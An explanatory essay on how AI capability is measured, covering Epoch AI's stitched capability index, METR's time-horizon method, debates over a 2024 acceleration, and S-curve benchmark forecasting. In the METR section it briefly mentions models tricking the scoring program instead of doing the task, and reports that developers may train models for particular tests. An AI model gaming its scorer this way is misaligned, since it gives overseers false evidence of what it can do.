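We first give the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's capability then equals the log-odds of its score on that test, which puts A at 1 and B at 2. On the hard test, A's log-odds are about −3 and B's are about −1. A one-unit difference in capability therefore produces a two-unit difference in log-odds, so the hard test has a slope of 2. B would need another half unit of capability to reach 50%, so the test's difficulty is 2.5. C's score of 88% on the hard test has log-odds of about 2. Dividing that by the slope puts C one unit above the test's difficulty, at 3.5.

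B scored 88% on the easy test and C scored 88% on the hard one, so the scale places C 1.5 units higher. It also predicts that C would score about 97% on the easy test, which someone could check. This works only because A and B took both tests. If neither had taken the hard test, the scores could not determine its difficulty or C's capability.

The easy test's difficulty and slope were free choices. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves a(C − D) unchanged. Neither changes the predicted scores, so the data can't determine where zero is or how big a unit is. Ho and colleagues settled this by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability of 0 therefore means a predicted score of 50% on WinoGrande, not an absence of ability, and a model at 2 isn't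 twice as capable as a model at 1.

The real grid had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these do little to connect the tests. After they fixed WinoGrande's two numbers, 253 unknowns remained. No set of values can match all 1,324 scores exactly, so a computer looks for the set that minimizes the squared errors, with a small penalty against extreme values. The predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points, which is accurate enough to separate GPT-4 from GPT-5 but not to rank two models released in the same month.

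### Half a unit a year, and a bend in 2024

On this scale, the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 1.60, GPT-4o scored 1.77, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 scores from before 2023, the rate fell to 0.42 units a year, though the earlier data cover only a handful of models.

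The line with one bend rises by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 units a year afterward. The later slope is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling that would have counted as an acceleration. With the older data included, the ratio was about 1.7 and the bend came in mid-2024.

Ho and colleagues' detector for accelerations gave false alarms in 38% of simulated histories on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on noise and record length. Even if the detector caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely when progress had sped up as when it hadn't. An alarm should then raise someone's confidence in a speedup from 50% to about 72%. The real data fell just short of triggering an alarm, so the detector alone gives little reason to be confident that progress sped up.

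With moderate noise, the detector flagged a simulated doubling of the pace within two or three months. Ho and colleagues recommend using it alongside other evidence, as a prompt to look more closely.

The date of the bend is also uncertain. Many people credit the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. A fit that allows only one sharp bend gives a single date even if the real change was gradual. In a post about the paper, Ho and colleagues say that real accelerations might be more continuous and need methods designed for gradual change.

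### The Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026

Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, it covers 59 benchmarks and scores 264 models. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian modelling for the index because the results naturally include uncertainty. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the index has no maximum. Those two models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one original unit equals roughly 24 ECI points.

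Epoch AI published these estimates from the data of September 1, 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
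| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

Claude Fable 5 led the other two top models by less than a point, and each of their intervals is almost six points wide or more, so the order of the three is very uncertain. The interval for o1 is much narrower, partly because o1 lies between the two models whose values Epoch AI fixes.

Scores can change after a model's release because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds data. In June, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, both scores were about 1.5 points higher, although neither model had changed. That increase equals roughly six weeks of progress at the recent rate. A chart that mixed scores from different editions would therefore show progress that never happened, though the error would be smaller than from mixing versions of the Intelligence Index.

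Epoch AI also fits separate trends for reasoning models and earlier kinds of model. Among models that set a record for their kind, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. The reasoning trend also starts nearly five points above the other in September 2024. Reasoning models thus seem to have brought a one-off jump, worth about nine months of progress at the old rate, followed by faster growth.

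This comparison is better evidence of an acceleration than the bend in the original paper. It includes another year of releases, and it splits the models by how they work rather than by searching for the date that gave the largest change. The sample is still small, with 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 others. The grouping is also rough, because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

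### Are the units equal?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics object that this equal spacing comes from the assumed curve. On a test with a slope of 1, the logistic formula treats the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% as equal gains of one unit. Nobody has shown by measurement that these gains are equal in any other sense. IQ scores have the same weakness. The gaps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by convention, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to represent equal differences in intelligence.

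More benchmark scores can't show by themselves which capability scale is right. If someone stretches the upper half of the scale, moves the benchmark difficulties to match, and bends each benchmark's curve accordingly, every predicted score stays the same. Only the assumption that all benchmarks have the same curve, apart from its position and steepness, rules out the stretched scale. That assumption is doubtful for a test with a long tail of very hard questions, or one with separate clusters of easy and hard questions.

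Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two did about equally well at predicting scores left out of the fit. The choice between these curves therefore makes little difference to the predictions, but it changes the distances between capability levels, and the data don't show which curve is right. On the straight line, going from 50% to 73% takes about three times as large a gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%.

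The logistic curve is nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, so the two curves disagree mostly near the ends. A stitched scale can place a model using tests on which it scores in the middle, even if it scores close to 100% on others. The choice of curve might therefore change the distance between two similar models without much effect on the overall rise since 2023. The log-odds of a single benchmark are more limited, because there are no mid-range scores from other tests to use once scores approach the top.

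Some conclusions don't depend on the scale's units. If GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 above GPT-4, then the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 on any scale that keeps this order, because the first gain includes the second.

Comparing the sizes of two separate gains is riskier. The paper's estimates are about 0.6 units for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1.0 for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet many people found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest two explanations: more notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the change felt more gradual, and the estimates for older models are unreliable. People may also not perceive equal steps on the scale as equal.

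The claim that progress nearly doubled in 2024 carries this risk because it compares the gains in two periods. A scale that compressed the upper range would show a smaller acceleration or none. Proponents of such a scale should have a reason for it besides removing the acceleration, but defenders of the logistic scale don't have a strong independent reason for theirs either.

### One number for many skills

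A single capability score works only to the extent that models good at one thing are also good at others, which they mostly are. Krakauer analysed four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and found that one underlying factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share fell to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived.

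That fall might mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the later group had only four models. Saturation could also cause the fall. If all four models score close to the ceiling on a test, most of the remaining differences between them are due to chance, and chance differences on one test don't match those on another. The common factor would then explain less even if the models were no more specialised than before.

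The stitched scale's prediction errors are better evidence that models specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified's programming tasks than expected from its overall capability. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than expected and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic put more effort into code, and Google DeepMind into tasks with images.

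A model's rank can depend heavily on the skill being tested. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, six models each lead at least one of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind the leader overall but has the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. The overall ranking would mislead a company choosing a model for that kind of work.

Epoch AI addresses this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might have a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, which means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The separate indices help compare models within a field, but the general index still requires some balance between fields, and no balance is correct for every purpose.

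At present, that balance depends on which benchmarks happen to exist. The stitched scale uses one average score per benchmark, so MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions count as a single result. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Using results for individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks don't publish them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rigorous science of AI evaluation needs such data, partly because it would let researchers diagnose in more detail what a test measures.

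Developers could also distort the scale by training their models for particular tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large, so the result is not good evidence of training for the test or selective reporting. It also can't rule out either practice for individual models, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weights models do more of this than others.

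### Did the tests change in 2024, or the models?

The index's apparent acceleration in 2024 coincided with a wave of new benchmarks, many of them in mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, the tasks that reasoning models are best at. If these benchmarks shifted the index towards those skills, it would overstate how much the models' general capability improved. Part of the acceleration would come from a change in what the index measures.

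Errors in the estimated slopes could also distort the scale. In the ECI's fit, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. The fit divides each gain in log-odds by the slope, so steeper slopes do no harm if they are estimated correctly, but underestimating a slope inflates the gain. For example, if a new test has a true slope of 1.5 and the fit estimates it as 1, a real gain of 0.4 units raises the log-odds by 0.6, and the fit records it as 0.6 units.

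The penalty against extreme values might make the index overstate recent gains relative to earlier ones. Without the penalty, the new benchmarks come out about twice as steep as the old ones. If those slopes are more accurate, the overstatement is about a third, and a measured doubling of the pace would really be an increase of about 50%. This calculation is rough because removing the penalty also changes the other estimates, but it suggests that the slopes could explain only part of the acceleration.

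Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out a random group of benchmarks each time. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark as the fixed point also made little difference. These robustness checks show that the overall trend doesn't depend on a few tests. But a random selection usually contains the same mixture of older and newer tests as the full set, so any distortion from that mixture would remain.

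Evidence from other measures is mixed. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in a group of mathematics benchmarks, though most of these are also recent and steep. WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no clear acceleration. It is a useful comparison because changes in the mixture of tests can't affect a single benchmark, but its record is noisier than one based on 59 benchmarks. The length of task that models can complete shows a similar acceleration, but this measure has its own problems with joining short tasks to long ones.

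### Tests that are too hard or too easy

The scale is least reliable for benchmarks on which every model scores near 0% or near 100%. Suppose the best model so far has a capability of 2 and scores 2% on a new test. A slope of 4 and a difficulty of about 3 would explain this, but so would a slope of 1 and a difficulty of about 5.9. If the next model has a capability of 3, it should score about 53% in the first case and 5% in the second.

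Scores from weaker models would help little in practice. A steep curve falls towards zero faster than a shallow one, but the difference in scores is tiny. A model at 1.5 would score 0.3% with a slope of 4 and 1.2% with a slope of 1. On a test of 100 questions, it might well get none right in either case.

Errors of this kind also affect the models' capability estimates. In the example with three models, if A had scored 2% on the hard test instead of 5%, the same calculation would give the test a slope of 2.9 and a difficulty of 2.3, and C's estimated capability would fall from 3.5 to 3.0. A difference of three questions in 100 for the weakest model would change the estimate for the strongest by half a unit, which is almost a year of progress at the rate in the paper. Estimates from a large grid are more stable because many other scores help to place each test on the scale, but the newest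 and hardest benchmarks have the fewest of these scores.

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and they give those difficulties wider error bars. Better models will eventually score in the middle of the curve, which will correct the estimate. Until then, the distance between today's models and the hardest tests, which is the number people would most like to know, is one of the least trustworthy on the scale.

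Faulty questions add to the problem at the top of the curve. The first version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers. Without a correction, scores could have levelled off near 57%, and the fit would have produced extremely high difficulty estimates for the remaining problems. Epoch AI's correction raises a raw score of 45% to 79%. Because the correction is so large, any mistake in the estimated error rate affects the estimated capability of every model that took the test.

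Epoch AI includes a model in one of its separate indices only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. The general index requires only four benchmark scores of any size. A stricter rule would make its estimates more reliable but would remove some models, including new ones that few people have tested.

Running more models on more tests would help more. Models of middling ability are the most useful because they score above the floor on new benchmarks and below the ceiling on old ones, as model B did in the example. They rarely get attention when a new test comes out, since developers and journalists want to know how the strongest model did.

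## Measuring task length instead of percent correct

The Epoch Capabilities Index has arbitrary units, but METR, whose software tasks Ord analysed, uses a scale in minutes and hours. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks like METR's.

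### How METR calculates a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the collection METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. The shortest take a person well under a minute and the longest about 30 hours.

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For example, successful attempts of one, two and four hours give a task length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time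 horizons*, report that METR lacked a usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, the model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and change those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. α represents the model's overall strength, and β is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

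This is the logistic formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of the time humans take in place of difficulty. METR bases a task's difficulty on that time, while stitching estimates it from the models' own scores.

Suppose that a model has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6. Its horizon is 2⁷ minutes, or 2 hours 8 minutes, and the curve predicts these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
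|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

The same curve reaches 80% at about 26 minutes, so this model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the two horizons aren't separate measurements. Thomas Kwa of METR, who co-wrote the original 2025 paper on time horizons, points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very long tasks. The extra successes make the curve less steep, which can reduce the predicted success rate on short tasks even if the model does them as well as before.

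A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

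The human times in METR's suite come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who already knows the code would often finish a two-hour task in less time.

### How the ceiling returns

Task length has no maximum, so a horizon can keep growing after a percentage would have stopped. Adding harder tasks also needn't lower the horizon. If a model solves 102 of 170 tasks and METR adds 58 long ones that it can't do, its raw score falls from 60% to 45%, but its horizon should stay about the same because the curve already predicted failure on tasks of that length.

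But METR can locate the point of 50% success only if the model fails often enough on some tasks. Suppose that an estimate depended entirely on ten 16-hour tasks, with a β of 0.6. Three successes would give a horizon of 6 hours, five would give 16 hours, seven would give 43 hours, and nine would give about 200 hours. Ten would give no finite answer, because moving the curve further to the right would always improve the fit. In practice, the shorter tasks and a penalty against extreme values help constrain the curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the penalty that had affected its measurements.

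METR's first published horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To get the interval, METR redrew its sample of tasks at random many times and recalculated the horizon each time. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The larger suite narrowed that interval only temporarily. The table combines estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) with the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate that Cotra discussed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026).

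| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, and Cotra called the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. But Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated.

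On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Like an ordinary benchmark, the task suite has a ceiling. Near it, the estimates for strong models spread out and their intervals overlap, whereas ordinary benchmark scores bunch together below 100%.

The number of long tasks limits the precision more than the total number does. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. The first suite had few tasks even at moderate lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 blog post, notes that just six tasks fell between two and four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of them. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in a potentially dangerous skill, and that a developer could raise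 a model's horizon by training it on such contests. The claim about Anthropic is speculation, but the small number of tasks does make the estimate sensitive to one kind of skill.

### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

An 80% or 50% success rate is too low for work in which mistakes are serious and hard to spot. A 99% horizon would be more useful for such work, but Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

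Measuring rare failures takes many tasks. A model with a true success rate of 99% has a 74% chance of passing 30 tasks without a failure, and a model with a true rate of 97% has a 40% chance. A perfect result on 30 tasks would hardly separate them. On 300 tasks, the first model should fail about three and the second about nine. The tasks also have to be varied, or the sample could miss the kind of problem that the model fails on in ordinary use.

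Faulty tasks would be an even bigger problem. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98% at every length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Faults that shift a 50% horizon slightly can make a 99% horizon meaningless. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, but this is an extrapolation from two trends that come from the same fitted curves.

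### The seam between short and long tasks

No single set includes tasks of every length from seconds to days, so METR combined very short tasks it wrote for weak models with HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of long machine-learning problems. The chart's results for early models depend mostly on the short tasks, and its results for recent models depend mostly on the long ones.

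The January revision showed how much the mix of tasks affects the estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The estimated horizon for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The gap between the two models grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9, although neither model had changed.

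Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old task suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The human times are another weak point, because METR had measurements for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has warned that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the long tasks take half as long as METR assumes, the strongest models' horizons should also be about half as long, while GPT-4's would hardly change. The average doubling time from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 would then rise from 4.9 months to 5.8.

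*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human times affect METR's results. Allowing for uncertainty in each task's time widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a person giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. If every human time were off by as much as different people's times typically vary, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

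The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor doesn't change the trend. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. That assignment would make the harder tasks look too short relative to the easier ones, so it could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

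### The November 2026 update

METR extended its measurements beyond the old suite on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

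Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.6-fold when it doubles every 196 days.

A rough check gives a similar rate. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the horizon grew from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 40 for GPT-6 Astra in September, which is one doubling every four months. But this check is weak because the estimate for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower figure would give a doubling time of about 2.4 months, while the upper one would mean that the horizon shrank.

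Models did worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been sceptical of rapid AI timelines, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

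These failures are hard to plot on the same chart, because estimating a time horizon requires tasks of many lengths, including some that the model completes. If no model produces a useful evaluation, we know the task is too hard for now, but not whether the models are one doubling away or ten. Human completion time may also be a poor guide to difficulty here, because judging a philosophical argument could be hard for a model even when it takes a person only a few minutes.

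Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from scores on Epoch AI's index. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data.

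The comparison has two weaknesses, both among the objections Naam answers. The long horizons are extrapolated from another index, so part of the gap could be conversion error. The company data may also include requests that no model could fulfil. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the example curve with a β of 0.6, that would cut the measured 80% horizon by a factor of about five, which would explain a good part of a 33-fold gap, but not all of it.

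METR agrees with Naam about the direction of the difference. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. In METR's follow-up work, models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. A horizon of 40 hours is therefore good evidence about long, checkable software tasks but poor evidence that a model could replace an employee for a week.

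### What a doubling measures

The exponential shape of METR's chart depends partly on how the tasks are spaced. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks lasting one minute, two minutes, four minutes and so on, and a model solves every task up to its horizon. Each doubling of the horizon then adds the same number of points to the raw score. Kwa puts the range of lengths in the original suite at a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so each doubling would add about 7.5 points if the tasks were evenly spaced. The real spacing is uneven, and a doubling adds about six points.

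A model series that gained 12 points a year would therefore quadruple its horizon every year. Its progress would be a straight line when plotted as percentages and an exponential curve when plotted in hours, even though both plots are based on the same answers. The exponential curve is therefore not extra evidence that capability itself is growing exponentially.

Hours are still a reasonable unit, because people care how much work a model can do. But they are useful only to the extent that the time a task takes people predicts whether models succeed at it, and this varies by subject. The connection is strong on METR's software tasks, but METR found that it was weak on a set of video-understanding tasks. Kwa notes that in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with models' success, although price should roughly track the hours of work.

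The absolute horizon also differs between fields. METR applied the same method to other fields and found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Even within METR's software tasks, an extra minute of human time can add different amounts of difficulty. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds an equal amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated from the data how human time relates to difficulty for AI, requiring only that longer tasks never be easier on average. They used all 228 tasks and results from 26 models.

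The conversion was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, except that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was only slightly harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in capability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

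To check their version, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of related problems, fitted the curves to about four-fifths of the families, and predicted results on the rest. They compared their two new statistical models with a version of METR's method that uses one slope for all AI models. The new ones did better on all 12 measures. Most of the advantage came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models it was too small to be certain. Some of the new estimates for AI models in that range fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

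They also found that repeated runs carry less information than they seem to. If a model's six runs at each task had been independent, with the probability of success given by the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of six would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. This matches METR's description of GPT-5, which always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others. The time a task takes humans is therefore a useful guide to difficulty on average, but it leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for a particular model.

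Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's capability directly, without converting it into minutes, and rescaled the estimates to fit METR's chart. The rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. They matched more closely than the study's own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption had averaged out the flat stretch, so its chart tracks capability well even where the labels in minutes are wrong.

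That agreement may not last beyond 30 hours, where the data end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for longer tasks to follow the same straight line, since another stretch could be flat or unusually steep. This matters for the November update, which adds much longer tasks with estimated human times to the suite. If the conversion is flat between one day and one week, models could cross that range with little improvement.

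Kwa had already conceded in January that a flexible curve would be better than METR's two-parameter one, particularly for 80% horizons. He said METR kept the simpler method because it wanted people to understand the method, had too few tasks to estimate many more parameters, and already had to fit about 300,000 curves to calculate its intervals. Another METR researcher, Alexander Barry, tried flexible curves and found no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because he fitted a separate curve for each model, while their curves share one shape.

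Kwa defends the paper more broadly by saying it was meant to estimate the long-run growth rate of horizons, which doesn't require an exact horizon for any model. He argues that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because horizons have since grown by several orders of magnitude.

This works better for estimating the overall trend than for detecting a change in it, because uncertainty about GPT-2's horizon hardly affects the long-run rate but can determine whether progress appears to have sped up. Suppose GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes. If GPT-2's was 0.5 seconds, the doubling time between the two was about 5.6 months, not much longer than the 4.9 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. If GPT-2's was 3 seconds, the earlier doubling time was about 8 months, and progress sped up considerably.

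### Do two scales confirm the acceleration?

METR's horizons began growing faster in 2024, around the time of the bend in the stitched capability scale. Since then, the doubling time on the January suite has been 89 days, compared with 196 days over the long run. If the two scales were independent, their agreement would be strong evidence that AI progress sped up.

METR's method and the stitched scale are independent in some important ways. Neither uses release dates to estimate a model's capability, so neither assumes a trend. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while the stitched scale doesn't use human times. METR also tests GPT-4 and recent models on the same suite of tasks, so the concern about new benchmarks replacing old ones mostly doesn't apply to its results since 2023.

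Errors in the human times could explain some of the acceleration METR reports, but how much depends on the starting point. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. At the long-run pace, the best horizon would have grown from there to about 36 minutes by November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out with a horizon of 320 minutes. To erase that speed-up, METR would have to be overstating the human times for long tasks ninefold relative to short ones. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, the long-run pace gives about 115 minutes by then, so an overstatement of 2.8 times would be enough.

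The difference arises because horizons barely grew between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A relative error of 2.8 times is conceivable because METR has measured so few of the longest tasks, but an error of nine times is much harder to believe. Timing errors therefore probably don't explain the whole contrast between the slow year before GPT-4o and the fast growth after it. They could more easily explain why growth since 2023 looks faster than the long-run trend.

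The flat stretch found by Nguyen and Fithian can't have produced much of the acceleration on METR's published chart, even though the leading models crossed it at the right time. GPT-4o was near its lower end, and by February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed its upper end with a horizon of about an hour. If METR's estimates had followed the true conversion, they would have jumped there after only a modest gain in capability. Instead, they track the directly estimated capabilities almost exactly.

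That near-perfect match, however, is better evidence that the two scales' data are similar than that their units are right. Both METR's chart and the stitched scale treat equal steps in log-odds as equal gains in capability. If that assumption exaggerates recent gains, it could do so on both scales, and they would still agree.

They also draw heavily on similar skills. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and notes that all three focus mainly on programming and mathematics. Both fields are natural targets for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, because a program can often check the answers. Faster progress from such training would be a real improvement in the models, not a measurement error, but it would be narrower than an acceleration in AI capabilities generally.

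The exception was WeirdML, where models work without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has neglected this kind of work. The test could help distinguish a general speed-up from one limited to heavily trained skills, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration of the size seen elsewhere could have gone undetected.

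## Forecasting a benchmark score with an S-curve

People who build or rely on a benchmark often want to know what the best models will score next year, and when the benchmark will no longer distinguish between them. A common approach is to fit an S-curve to the scores so far and extend it. This works tolerably well once scores are climbing fast, but poorly while they are still close to the floor.

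### How to fit the curve

The forecaster starts by choosing an input. The release date is the simplest choice because it is public. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is closer to a cause of progress, but many developers keep it secret, and using it also requires a guess about future compute. The forecaster can also use a capability score based on other tests, such as the stitched scale, and extrapolate that score before predicting the benchmark score.

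If the input is the date, the logistic curve is

score = F + (L − F) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the date, F is the floor, L is the upper limit, t₀ is the date of the inflection point, and k determines how fast the score climbs. This formula is the same as the one that converts capability into a score, but with the date in place of capability, so it also assumes that capability grows steadily.

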